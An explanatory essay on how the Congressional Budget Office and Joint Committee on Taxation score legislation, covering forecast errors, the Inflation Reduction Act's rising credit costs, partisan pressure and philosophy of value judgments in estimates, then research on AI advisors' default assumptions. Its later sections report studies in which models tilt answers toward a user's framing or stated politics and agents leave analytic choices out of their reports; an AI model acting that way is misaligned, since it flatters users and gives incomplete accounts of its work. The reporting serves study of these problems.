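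CBO's deficit forecasts have been too high about two-thirds of the time since 1985. The average size of the error is 1.1 percent of GDP, but if overestimates and underestimates offset each other, the average is an overestimate of only 0.2 percent. These figures imply that a typical overestimate was about 1 percent of GDP and a typical underestimate about 1.4 percent. The underestimates were probably larger because a recession can raise the deficit faster than good news reduces it. An earlier CBO review found that the White House's near-term errors were about as large as CBO's.

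RealClearMarkets (2026) singles out corporate tax revenue, which CBO underestimated by 25 percent in 2022, 10 percent in 2024 and 9 percent in 2025. The last two errors are well below CBO's average error for that tax, 18 percent. A low forecast also doesn't clearly favor higher taxes. If analysts expected companies to earn $2 trillion and they earned $2.2 trillion, the analysts would underestimate revenue, but they would also underestimate the cost of a one-point cut in the tax rate, scoring it at $20 billion instead of $22 billion.

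These reviews test the baseline more directly than they test scores. Analysts can compare a year's revenue with their forecast, but they usually can't observe what revenue would have been without a particular law.

### The clean energy credits of 2022

The Inflation Reduction Act's score is critics' best example of an estimate that went wrong. The act offered tax credits for wind and solar power, electric vehicles and clean manufacturing. Most had no overall limit, so the cost depended on how many people and companies claimed them.

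People usually quote the original estimate for the Inflation Reduction Act's energy and climate provisions as about $370 billion. CRFB's *CBO Scores IRA with $238 Billion of Deficit Reduction* puts them at $391 billion through 2031, while JCT staff estimated $270 billion for the tax credits alone. By mid-2023 JCT had raised its figure to $663 billion, according to the Tax Foundation. In February 2024 CBO added $428 billion to its projection, which the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* noted was more than the original cost. Goldman Sachs estimated $1.2 trillion.

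Some of these comparisons use estimates that cover different years. Reuters' *US clean energy tax subsidies to cost $825 billion over 10 years* compares an estimate of $825 billion for 2025 to 2035 with the first estimate of $270 billion, which covered 2022 to 2031 and included the years when the credits were new. Matching the years removes most of the "trillion-dollar miss" on the Affordable Care Act, but the estimates in CRFB's *IRA Energy Provisions Cost Could Double With New Emissions Rule* show that the energy gap remains.

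| What the estimate includes | Cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, through 2031 | About $400 billion | |
| Higher inflation, more claims and looser rules than expected | $660 billion | About $260 billion |
| A proposed rule on vehicle emissions | $870 billion | $210 billion |
| Two more years, 2032 and 2033 | $1.1 trillion | About $230 billion |

About a third of the increase comes from counting more years. Nearly another third comes from a regulation that would lead carmakers to sell more electric vehicles. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed it after the law passed, so nobody scoring the bill in 2022 could have included it.

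Part of the remaining $260 billion comes from the baseline. Congress passed the law under reconciliation instructions from 2021, so JCT staff measured it against the 2021 revenue baseline, as Tax Notes explains. CBO had prepared that forecast before the worst of the inflation. Regulators also interpreted the law generously, for example by letting leased cars qualify for a credit with fewer restrictions. Analysts are supposed to anticipate how agencies will carry out a law, so some of that counts as their error, and underestimating demand plainly does. Swagel said in 2024 that costs were "much higher" than JCT had first projected, and The Hill's *Greater-than-expected investment in EVs, wind, solar swells cost of Inflation Reduction Act* reports that CBO expected more people to claim the vehicle credits.

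The error mattered because an extra $260 billion would more than cancel the law's estimated $238 billion of deficit reduction. But independent forecasters made it too. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Budgetary Cost of Climate and energy provisions in the Inflation Reduction Act* raised its estimate from $385 billion to $1,045 billion, partly because it moved its ten-year period forward by one year. The libertarian Cato Institute, a critic of the law, says that both government and private estimates were too low and puts the cost between $936 billion and $1.97 trillion. Deliberate favoritism at JCT is therefore an unlikely explanation, although forecasters who rely on the same research can all make the same mistake. Nobody will learn what the original credits would have cost over ten years, because the 2025 tax law ended many of them early.

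Other errors have favored Republicans. CBO overestimated the savings from ending the mandate penalty. It also overestimated, by $23 billion, how much the 2025 act's student loan changes would reduce recorded spending that year.

A few famous cases can't establish a pattern, since critics pick the ones that suit them. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, supports a bill that would make CBO compare the scores of major laws with their actual costs. This review would be useful for credits and programs whose cost the government can count, but it couldn't cover most tax changes.

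### A push toward one kind of policy

Sarin and Republican critics think the same process leans in opposite directions. Sarin objects to the rules, which she thinks can produce results that aren't neutral even when the analysts are, as with the ten-year window and the child tax credit. She wants lawmakers to ask for other measures, such as a bill's effect on child poverty or emissions, and academics to help produce them.

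The Substack newsletter libertylensecon argued in June 2025 that the errors tend to favor Democrats. It cited the energy credits, the Affordable Care Act, and corporate tax revenue that came in 17 percent higher than CBO expected after the 2017 tax cuts. That 17 percent gap is about the size of CBO's average one-year error for the tax, and inflation explains much of the extra revenue the government has collected since 2018. The newsletter's criticism of method is stronger, because conventional estimates leave out any extra work a tax cut encourages.

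Sarin's complaint and the newsletter's can both be right, because they concern different rules. Excluding benefits makes social programs look worse, and excluding growth makes some tax cuts look worse. Finding the overall lean is much harder, because it requires a view of what Congress would do with better information. Sarin imagines lawmakers who see how many children a program would lift out of poverty, while her opponents imagine lawmakers who see how much investment a tax cut would produce. Each is also making a claim about what lawmakers ought to care about. The rules haven't discouraged borrowing, since federal debt is a much larger share of GDP than it was in the 1970s.

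Defenders of CBO answer that Congress writes the rules, an argument that former director Holtz-Eakin makes at the American Action Forum. When the Trump administration accused CBO's staff of donating to Democrats, he replied that Democrats had been extremely skeptical when he arrived from the Bush White House, but that CBO had remained nonpartisan. He added that if the administration sincerely disagreed with JCT about the 2025 tax bill, the Treasury could publish its own estimates, which it hadn't done. In July 2017, during the fight over repealing the Affordable Care Act, all eight former directors, appointed by Congresses under both parties, wrote to congressional leaders objecting to attacks on the agency's integrity.

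Holtz-Eakin also defended the agency against OpenTheBooks. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that analysts had scored the health law against a baseline more than a year and a half old, so "of course it was going to be wrong."

Analysts can say that Congress wrote the rules they follow. That is a good defense of the analysts but a poor defense of the results, because a rule can tilt an estimate no matter who wrote it. Analysts also make some of the choices themselves, such as which elasticities to use, and JCT staff decide how much weight to give each of their economic models.

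The defenders also argue that opponents need a number they both accept. When a Republican says a bill costs nothing and a Democrat says it costs $5 trillion, a CBO estimate lets them argue about the policy instead of the arithmetic. An estimate can do this even if it is wrong by 20 percent, as long as both parties believe neither controlled it.

### What complaints from both sides prove

Complaints from both parties don't show that CBO is neutral, though its defenders sometimes cite them as evidence. Politicians have a reason to complain about any number that makes their bill harder to pass, whether or not it is accurate. Suppose analysts always underestimated the cost of spending programs by 20 percent and got tax cuts exactly right. Republicans would complain, correctly, that the estimates favored Democrats. Democrats would complain too, because even the low estimates would stop some of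 their bills.

Both sides objected to CBO's estimate for the IRS enforcement money. Sarin thinks the forecast of about $180 billion in extra tax was far too low. Representative Andrew Clyde, a Republican, thinks it was far too high, because CBO expected $7.1 billion by the end of fiscal year 2024 and the Biden administration had reported only $1.3 billion. CBO answered that the $1.3 billion came from two particular efforts against wealthy taxpayers, and that the IRS had never tracked the total. CBO had already reduced its forecast because the IRS was slow to hire auditors, and Congress later took some of the money back. Clyde may be right that the early forecast was too high, and Sarin may still be right about what a fully funded IRS could collect, so their disagreement doesn't show that the truth lies halfway between them.

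Complaints from both sides do make it harder to believe that CBO works for whoever is in charge. An agency that did so would please the majority. In 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers, yet CBO published estimates that their leaders attacked. President Trump called the agency "very hostile", and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said it had a long history of being "flat wrong".

### Pressure on the agency

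Swagel, who had worked in George W. Bush's Treasury Department, soon faced a proposal to fire him. On January 15, 2026, Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, introduced a House resolution titled *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (2026). It is one sentence long and gives no reasons. Under the 1974 budget act, either chamber can remove the director by passing its own resolution. Mills's resolution went to the House Budget Committee, and The Lobby News' *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* lists no action after that. A bill introduced the same day would rename the agency the "China Budget Office", according to the Congressional Record's index at GovInfo.

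Neither proposal is a serious threat on its own, but one chamber can fire the director by resolution without giving a reason, so the director has an incentive to avoid estimates that anger that chamber's majority. There is no sign that Swagel gave in to that incentive. The following month, CBO published a dynamic estimate that raised the projected cost of the 2025 tax law.

The libertylensecon newsletter also suggested that scorekeepers who refused to reform risked losing their role, and noted the recent layoffs in Washington. Letting outsiders check the scorekeepers' work could make the estimates more trustworthy, but an agency that changed its assumptions to keep Republican support would no longer be giving independent advice.

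### Could a reader change the assumptions?

CBO publishes a lot, but less than a skeptical reader would need. CBO (2026) reports that in 2025 it released 51 data files, along with computer code and simple tools for trying out different assumptions. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale used the code from one of its tax models to build their own. CBO has also posted the model it uses to forecast health insurance premiums, and outsiders can run it with other inputs. Brady, of the National Taxpayers Union's research arm, credits the agency with moving its discussion of uncertainty from deep in the text to the front page of its estimates.

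The main obstacle is that many models use tax returns, health records or companies' private figures, which the law forbids CBO to release. In some cases it can't publish the model either, because someone could combine it with published projections to work out the confidential inputs. CBO also says that preparing code for outsiders takes time away from estimates Congress has asked for.

The proposed CBO Show Your Work Act would require the agency to publish enough for others to repeat its work and, where it couldn't, to explain why and say whom to ask for the data. *25 Reforms For Enhancing Transparency and Accountability at the Congressional Budget Office* (Brady, 2025) supports the bill and also recommends publishing confidence intervals, which show the range of plausible outcomes. CBO already gives such ranges for its economic and deficit forecasts. It says that producing them for individual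 bills would cause substantial delays, and that it usually knows much less about the likelihood of different outcomes than about the average outcome.

JCT's methods are harder to examine. The libertylensecon newsletter complains that outsiders can't see many of JCT's behavioral assumptions or how its staff combine the results of three economic models. This complaint doesn't depend on the direction of JCT's errors.

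### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a number

Even if CBO met all these standards, its analysts would still have to decide when the evidence was good enough to publish a number. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that such decisions always involve value judgments. Evidence never proves a scientific claim completely, so scientists have to decide whether it is strong enough to accept the claim. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should demand much better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

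Suppose analysts believe that a bill's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between $80 billion and $160 billion. If overestimating and underestimating are equally harmful, they should publish $120 billion. If each dollar of underestimate does three times as much harm as a dollar of overestimate, they should publish $140 billion, because the cost is then three times as likely to be below the estimate as above it. The evidence is the same in both cases, so aiming for the middle, as CBO does, is also a value choice, even though it looks neutral.

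Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject claims. They can report how probable a claim is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. One reason he gave was that people use the same finding for many purposes. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey may need different levels of confidence that a vaccine is safe, so no single verdict could suit both.

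On Jeffrey's view, CBO should give Congress the whole range from $80 billion to $160 billion, with the probabilities. A senator who feared debt could then plan for $140 billion, while one who feared losing a good program could plan for $100 billion. But a presiding officer can't rule on whether a range exceeds a limit. Congress could instead choose the weighting itself, for example by requiring scores that have a 75 percent chance of being high enough. Analysts would then only calculate the score, using the level of caution that elected officials had chosen.

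Rudner had anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's. He said that a scientist who states a probability has to accept that it is right, which raises the same question about how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey's defenders answer that someone can be 60 percent sure of something without first accepting a separate claim about that 60 percent. CBO has a more pressing practical problem, because analysts with two weak studies and a deadline may not have a probability to report.

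### Douglas, Betz and the conditional estimate

Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in 2000 by showing that value judgments can enter before anyone calculates a probability. One of her examples was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumors. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous than counting them as healthy does.

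Budget analysts face similar decisions when they choose which studies of capital gains to trust or which elasticities to include in a range. If they leave out an elasticity of 0.9 as implausible, every probability they report afterward depends on that decision. So Jeffrey's range of $80 billion to $160 billion would still depend on the analysts' value judgments, even if Congress chose which point in it to use.

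Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a claim needs, but not to count as evidence for it. An analyst worried about debt could demand strong evidence before counting savings from fraud audits, but couldn't lower the estimate because they dislike the program. CBO's analysts are unelected, which is a good reason for Congress, rather than the analysts, to decide in public how cautious estimates should be, as it did with the rules on anti-fraud spending.

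Gregor Betz defended value-free advice in 2013. He argued that experts can weaken their claims until almost no doubt is left, by giving a range, stating only what is possible, or making a claim conditional on an assumption. Every claim is uncertain in principle, but nobody thinks that accepting that water boils when heated requires a value judgment. Experts who keep to claims this certain can inform a decision without weighing the harm of being wrong.

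CBO used this method in June 2025, when it scored the Senate tax bill once against current law and once against the chairman's baseline. Saying "against this baseline, the cost is X" lets analysts avoid deciding which baseline is right, and two senators who disagree about that can both accept the statement.

But the condition covers only the baseline. X is still a point estimate, so Rudner's argument applies to it. Jeffrey would want a range instead. Betz's method could go further by adding "if the elasticity is 0.7" and then a condition for every other doubtful assumption, until what remained was close to arithmetic. The result would carry very little risk of error, but it would be nearly useless to a committee about to vote. Someone has to judge how many conditions to include, based on what the reader needs.

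Douglas's objection also survives in another form, because a conditional statement can be true and still mislead through the condition chosen. An analyst who published only the score against the chairman's baseline, clearly labeled, would have said nothing false, but most readers would have concluded that the bill reduced borrowing. Betz can answer that this concerns which truths to report, and that claims can be value-free even if their selection isn't. That seems right. For CBO, it means that most of the value judgments in a well-labeled estimate lie in which comparisons it includes and which one comes first.

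### Can published rules be hidden?

Congress set out the baseline rules in a 1985 law, and CBO has explained them many times. Sarin and others nevertheless write as if the scoring process concealed its values.

The value choices in an estimate can still be hidden from the people who use it. A reporter who writes that a bill costs $3.3 trillion usually leaves out the baseline, so within a day a conditional estimate becomes an unconditional claim. Other readers know which baseline was used but don't know how much it matters. To find out, they need an estimate made with a different baseline, which they often can't produce without confidential tax data.

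After the November 2025 hearing, Representative Ben Cline asked CBO to list and quantify every way in which its "current-law" baseline departs from current law. Congress itself had written the rules behind those departures and had been using them for 40 years. CBO replied that several of its publications already described the rules in detail, and gave him the total, $3.1 trillion. It also said that when a bill would renew a program the baseline already assumes will continue, analysts typically report the cost under current law too.

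## What AI advisors assume when the user does not say

When Representative Cline wanted to know what CBO's "current-law" baseline assumes, CBO could point him to published rules. Someone who asks a chatbot what a tax bill would cost usually has no such rules to consult. The answer depends on the baseline and the number of years counted, so when the user doesn't specify these, the model has to rely on default assumptions.

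Researchers have begun to measure these defaults. Many of the models they tested are no longer the latest, so the exact numbers matter less than whether models from different companies show the same pattern.

### Answering an incomplete question

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first looked at what real users leave out of their questions. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, an AI system that searches for sources and writes a report with citations. They found 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information missing from the first. The most common omission, in 45 percent of those cases, was the question's scope, such as the period, place or population.

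Researchers removed details such as scope and technical terms from test questions, then gave three agents both the original and edited versions. When the scope or the technical terms were missing, the answers usually fit the original question much less well. The citations still supported the text about as well, so a reader who checked the sources would have found little wrong.

Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on, and seldom asked the user. Answers with a stated assumption fell further short than the others in three of four comparisons. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when the user's meaning is hard to guess. If so, stating the assumption wouldn't be what made the answers worse.

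Three researchers in technical fields are a small sample, and their questions weren't about budgets. But this experiment is the closest to ordinary use, because nobody told the agents what to believe.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) lists typical mistakes that models make, such as assuming a question is about the United States when the user meant the United Kingdom, or ignoring a stated limit like "as of 2017". In a budget question, ignoring the date could lead a model to use the wrong year's baseline.

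### Which outcomes count most

An advisor describing a policy's effects has to decide which ones deserve attention. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) tried to estimate how much weight models give to different economic outcomes. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini play a minister or central bank governor deciding on a policy. Each prompt included forecasts for seven outcomes, and the model scored the policy from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). He combined five policies with 128 sets of forecasts and ran each of the 640 resulting prompts 100 times.

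| Outcome | Difference between the two forecasts | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Higher instead of lower | Down 15.9 |
| Environmental harm | Emissions and pollution rise instead of fall | Down 14.5 |
| Inequality | Gini index (a measure of income inequality) rises 2 points instead of falling 2 | Down 14.3 |
| Financial stability | Bank stress becomes more likely | Down 12.7 |
| Public debt | 90% of GDP instead of below 60% | Down 9.0 |
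| Inflation | 5% instead of about 2% | Down 7.1 |
| Growth | Rises by 2 percentage points instead of 0.5 | Up 2.9 |

Chupilkin reads this as a left-of-center set of priorities, but the ranking depends heavily on how far apart he set the forecasts. The two growth forecasts differed by only 1.5 percentage points, while the inflation forecasts differed by 3. Growth moved the score by about 2.0 per percentage point and inflation by about 2.4, so the model gave them nearly equal weight. The forecasts also covered only two years, and the effects of growth and debt build up over much longer periods, so a finance minister who cared a great deal about both might still rank them low.

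He ran the fiscal stimulus prompts on four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Unemployment had the largest effect in every one, but its size ranged from 12 to 42 points. High debt lowered the score by 6 points in one model and 18 in another.

Every prompt required a verdict with no explanation. An advisor that gives no recommendation doesn't have to produce such a number. The same priorities might still influence which effects it mentions first or leaves out, but the experiment didn't test that.

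### A budget with no starting point

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among twelve areas. Each model did this six times for Spain, with $390 billion to spend, and six times for Germany, with $1.2 trillion. The prompts described each country's problems, such as youth unemployment, housing and an aging population in Spain.

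| Area | Approximate share of actual European social spending | Average share in the models' budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 14–15% |
| Health | 25–30% | About 19% |
| Family | 8–10% | About 6% |
| Employment | 5–6% | About 11% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8–9% |

The comparison is flawed because the models had to fund education, justice, the environment and other areas that the listed shares of actual spending leave out. If those areas should get a fifth of the money, the comparable pension share would be about 34 percent. But they would have to take up nearly two-thirds of the budget to explain the whole difference, so the gap is mostly real.

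The prompt did not specify what CBO would call a baseline. It left open whether to start from Spain's current spending or from scratch, and the models' answers look like budgets written from scratch. That doesn't make them wrong, because the models weren't asked to reproduce the existing budget. But compared with actual spending, their average budget for Spain would take more than $100 billion a year from older people, many of whom paid contributions for decades. The answers could be defended as an ideal budget for a new country, but they would be reckless as changes to an existing country's budget.

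The researchers suggest that models favor topics that get the most public debate, such as housing, over those that take up the most of the budget. That is plausible, but the prompt mentioned the housing crisis, and their experiment can't separate the two effects. Answers also varied between models, and sometimes between runs of the same model. For pensions in Spain, Claude averaged 25.6 percent and GPT-4o averaged 7.9 percent. DeepSeek's figure for Spanish health care ranged from 7 to 24 percent across runs.

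Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán also cite a 2024 study by Fisher and colleagues on how such leanings affect users. After talking with a model that leaned liberal or conservative, people divided a budget among four parts of government more in line with the model's leaning, whatever their own politics.

### Predicting which way a policy works

Estimating a bill's cost requires predicting how people will respond, and AI models' predictions can lean ideologically too. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, gathered 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. They looked for those on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect opposite results, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring. Of the 878 findings that matched one side's expectation, 507 matched the pro-intervention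 side's and 371 matched the pro-market side's.

Twenty models predicted the direction of each effect. Commercial models with private weights were right 72.5 percent of the time when the evidence favored intervention and 64.1 percent when it favored markets. The gap was larger, at 14.2 percentage points, for models that anyone can download. Seventeen of the twenty models were more accurate when the evidence favored intervention. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the exceptions and did slightly better when it favored markets.

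The gap overstates how ideological the models are. Among the 878 findings, 58 percent favored intervention, and when the models predicted a side, they chose intervention about 60 percent of the time. A forecaster who guessed in roughly those proportions would also be right more often on the more common side. Matching the questions by difficulty, as Lee and colleagues did, doesn't remove this effect.

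The cause matters less to someone relying on the answer. The gap was 20 points in health care but only 1 in trade. Someone asking how patients would respond to a new insurance rule could therefore get a less reliable answer when the market-friendly prediction is correct, even if the answer makes no recommendation.

### One choice of method, two true answers

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading records for a large stock fund and the same six hypotheses to test, including one about whether trading volume had changed. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, worked separately, and wrote their own code.

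The agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it had grown by 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares found that it had fallen by 4.6 percent a year. Both can be right, because when the price of a share rises, people can trade fewer shares for more money. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95 percent of the variation in the agents' answers about volume. A similar choice determines whether the lead pipe bill is scored at $12 billion or at nothing.

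The most important choice explained 88 percent of the variation for a second hypothesis, 62 percent for a third, and only 14 to 21 percent for each of the remaining three.

These agents had no assigned opinions, so their choices were their ordinary defaults, which depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87 percent of the Sonnet agents used one method and all of the Opus agents used another. When Gao and Xiao ran the same test on 35 OpenAI agents, 34 counted volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A company that upgraded its advisor to a new model could get a different answer to a routine question without anyone deciding to change the method.

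Agreement among agents can also mislead. All 150 agents estimated change over time with the same kind of trend line. In an earlier study of similar questions, 58 percent of human research teams used a different approach, which no agent tried. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the instructions may have encouraged the agents to use the same method.

The researchers also tried two ways to narrow the spread of answers. Written reviews by other AI agents left it almost unchanged. Showing agents the five top-rated reports narrowed it sharply for some measures, but mostly because the agents copied what they saw. When measuring volume, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

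### What happens when the analyst has an opinion

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave agents the same data but opposing beliefs. One of its four questions was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. In an earlier study, 42 human research teams with a stated view on immigration had analyzed the same international survey. Teams that opposed immigration tended to find that it reduced support, and teams that favored it tended to find the reverse. The two groups' estimates of the change in support for each one-percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the population differed by 2.8 points on average.

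The researchers gave each AI agent a paragraph stating a belief and told it to analyze the data rigorously. The agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the hundred to report. Agents with opposing beliefs ended up 2.0 points apart, or 72 percent of the human gap. Even when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection to welfare attitudes, the two groups reported different results.

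The agents could reach different results without making obvious mistakes. They could measure immigration by how many immigrants live in a country, which tended to give negative results, or by how many arrive, which tended to give positive ones. They could also interpret the same result differently. When a simple analysis showed a slightly negative effect, an agent opposed to immigration took it as evidence, while one in favor attributed it to differences between countries and added controls.

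Across all four questions, 137 of the 160 reports, or 86 percent, passed a methodological review by another AI system. People with doctoral-level training in statistics checked 40 of the reports, and a majority of reviewers passed 78 percent of them. The human reviewers agreed only modestly, so a pass is weak evidence that an analysis was the right one. All the reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, which would not have mentioned the other 99 analyses.

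Miao and colleagues then collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review. About 71 percent gave a negative estimate. The results ranged about 2.8 times as widely as the margin of error in a typical single analysis. An analyst who published one estimate with its margin of error, without mentioning the choice of method, would make the answer look far more certain than it is.

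The evidence is mixed on whether any hint of a user's opinion will bend an AI analysis this much. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets. They used one dataset to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Some agents received neutral instructions, others were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and others were told to look for support for it.

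The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most skeptical and the most aggressive instructions, but calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. An AI auditor that could read the full record of each run threw out 57 percent of the analyses done under the most aggressive instructions, compared with 21 to 23 percent of those done under neutral or mildly slanted ones. The audit reduced the gap in support for the hypothesis but did not eliminate it.

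The two studies' results may differ because the agents did different amounts of searching. In the first round of the immigration experiment, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results, and the gap grew as they tried more models. If so, an offhand remark before a quick question should have little effect, while the same remark at the start of a long research task could matter a lot. The studies also used different models and measured different outcomes, so this is a guess that needs testing.

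Few people tell an AI advisor to oppose immigration, as experiments with assigned beliefs do, but even an advisor without a persona can make choices that its report leaves out. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, built a tool that compares agents' code with their written reports to find "silent decisions", choices in the code that the report never mentions. They also point out that when Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' choices into a prepared list of categories, about a third of 1,120 items didn't fit. A form asking an AI advisor to disclose the usual choices could therefore miss many of the ones it made.

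### Assumptions built into the question

Users supply some assumptions without meaning to. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. It used matched questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and questions built on opposing premises, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow.

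Changing the terms moved the models' position by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, toward the side that uses those terms. Changing the premise moved it by 1.14 points. New terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of matched pairs for seven models with downloadable weights, and in 4.2 percent for three private models.

Two of those private models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, came out in 2026, so newer systems can have this problem too. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 percent of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in at most 0.9 percent.

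In eight of the ten models, premises had a larger effect when the model wrote a free answer than when it picked from a scale. Declining to choose a side may therefore do little to protect an advisor from the influence of a question's premises. Some of the premises' effect is reasonable, because a helpful answer to a question about strained services will discuss them. The researchers also wrote the opposing premises as separate questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the difference in answers.

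Stating the user's politics also changed the answers. Depending on the model, a self-described liberal and a self-described conservative got answers 0.6 to 1.5 points apart, whereas CBO would give both the same score for a bill. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

A budget question can contain a premise that seems neutral. Someone who asks how much the 2025 tax law cut taxes has already assumed that the 2017 rates would otherwise have expired. The model can answer with an accurate official figure, and the user may never learn that most of the cut disappears under another common measure.

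### The budget test nobody seems to have run

No one appears to have published an experiment in which models make a budget estimate without being told the baseline or the number of years. The nearest work, *GPS-Bench* (2026), instead tests whether models can predict if a bill will pass and what will follow.

The closest evidence on how AI advisors weigh the present against the future comes from household finance. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) fitted an economic model to the saving advice that AI systems gave and estimated a yearly discount factor of 1.034. A factor above one means that later years count for more. At 1.034, spending thirty years from now counts about 2.7 times as much as the same spending today, whereas a ten-year budget score gives it no weight. The figure probably reflects the ordinary advice to save for retirement, since the systems told people to spend less than they earned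 throughout their working lives. It doesn't show how the systems think Congress should treat future taxpayers. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) lists several studies that ask models to choose between rewards now and later, and in one of them the preferences varied.

Researchers could easily test what models assume by giving them the text of a bill, asking what it would cost, and recording which baseline and years each answer used, whether it counted interest or economic growth, and whether it disclosed these choices. The Senate tax bill of June 2025 looks well suited to this test, because one CBO score showed it increasing deficits and another score of the same text showed it reducing them.

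The bill would be a poor test because it is famous. News reports repeated its current-law score, so a model could recall it. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found agents reciting published findings instead of analyzing the data they were given. An invented bill, like the one for lead pipes, would be a better test because a model would have to choose its own baseline and budget window to produce a number.

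## Setting an AI advisor's default assumptions

An AI advisor trained never to recommend a policy still has to choose a baseline, a time period and which effects to count when it estimates what a policy would do, and it has to assume how people will respond. These choices often involve value judgments, which users are less likely to notice in an estimate than in a recommendation because a number looks like a fact. Anyone who designs or audits such a system has to decide what it should assume when the user hasn't specified, and how much of that it should disclose.

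### Do electric buses pay for themselves?

Suppose a city official asks an AI advisor whether electric buses would pay for themselves. They would cost $40 million more now than keeping the old diesel buses and save $4 million a year on fuel and maintenance. The quickest answer is that the city breaks even after ten years.

That answer leaves out interest. At 3 percent, $4 million saved in year ten is worth about $3 million today, so over ten years the buses lose money. Over fifteen years, they make money at 3 percent but lose it at 7 percent. The result also depends on what happens if the city keeps the old buses. If they need $15 million of repairs now to stay on the road, replacing them avoids that cost.

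| | Old buses need no repairs | Old buses need $15 million of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years at 3% | Loses $5.9 million | Gains $9.1 million |
| 10 years at 7% | Loses $11.9 million | Gains $3.1 million |
| 15 years at 3% | Gains $7.8 million | Gains $22.8 million |
| 15 years at 7% | Loses $3.6 million | Gains $11.4 million |

An advisor could give any of these eight answers without recommending anything or making a mistake in arithmetic.

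The table leaves out some effects. If cleaner air saved residents and their insurers $1 million a year on medical care, counting that money would turn the ten-year loss at 3 percent into a gain of more than $2.6 million, but none of the medical savings would reach the city's transport budget. The results also depend on people's behavior. The $4 million in annual savings might assume that depots charge the buses overnight, when electricity is cheap. If drivers have to recharge at midday and the savings fall to $3 million a year, the fifteen-year gain of $7.8 million becomes a loss of $4.2 million.

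Some of these questions have factual answers. A mechanic can inspect the old buses, and the manufacturer's other customers can report how long the batteries last. The first thing to find out is whether the old buses need the repairs, because the electric buses come out ahead in all four cases if they do and in only one of four if they don't. But an inspection can't show whether the city should count its residents' medical bills.

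### Five ways to handle a missing assumption

The designer has several options when a user leaves something out, and each has costs.

| Approach | Length | Consistency | Room for manipulation | Flattery of the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed, published default | One result and a line of assumptions | Everyone gets the same answer | People can move costs outside the period it covers | Very little |
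| The user's own assumptions | One result | Answers differ between users | Users can pick the inputs and quote the output | High if the advisor guesses what they want |
| Two or more baselines side by side | Doubles with each extra two-way choice | High if the set is fixed | Each side quotes the result it likes | Low, unless the order changes with the user |
| A range | Short | High if the limits are fixed | Each side quotes one end | Low |
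| A question back to the user | Short, but delays the answer | Depends on the reply | A leading question can steer the user | Moderate |

A fixed default is easy to check, but people who know it can plan around it, as congressional drafters do with the budget window. Suppose the advisor always counts ten years at a 3 percent discount rate, and a bus manufacturer lets the city pay $15 million of the price in year eleven. The advisor would report a gain of $9.1 million instead of a loss of $5.9 million, though paying later is really worth only about $4.2 million to the city. A better default would be to count the whole expected life of whatever the city is buying, which works for both short-lived purchases like laptops and long-lived ones like bridges.

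Using the user's assumptions works well when the user has stated them. If the city treasurer says the city borrows at 4.5 percent, the advisor should use that rate, which gives a fifteen-year gain of about $3 million. Guessing a user's assumptions is a bad idea. If the advisor counts fifteen years for someone who sounds like an environmental campaigner and ten for someone who sounds like a budget hawk, the two answers will differ by $13.6 million at 3 percent interest, and each person will hear what they hoped to hear. Even when users state their assumptions, a campaigner can try several combinations and post only the most favorable result. The advisor can discourage this by including the default result whenever a user asks for different assumptions.

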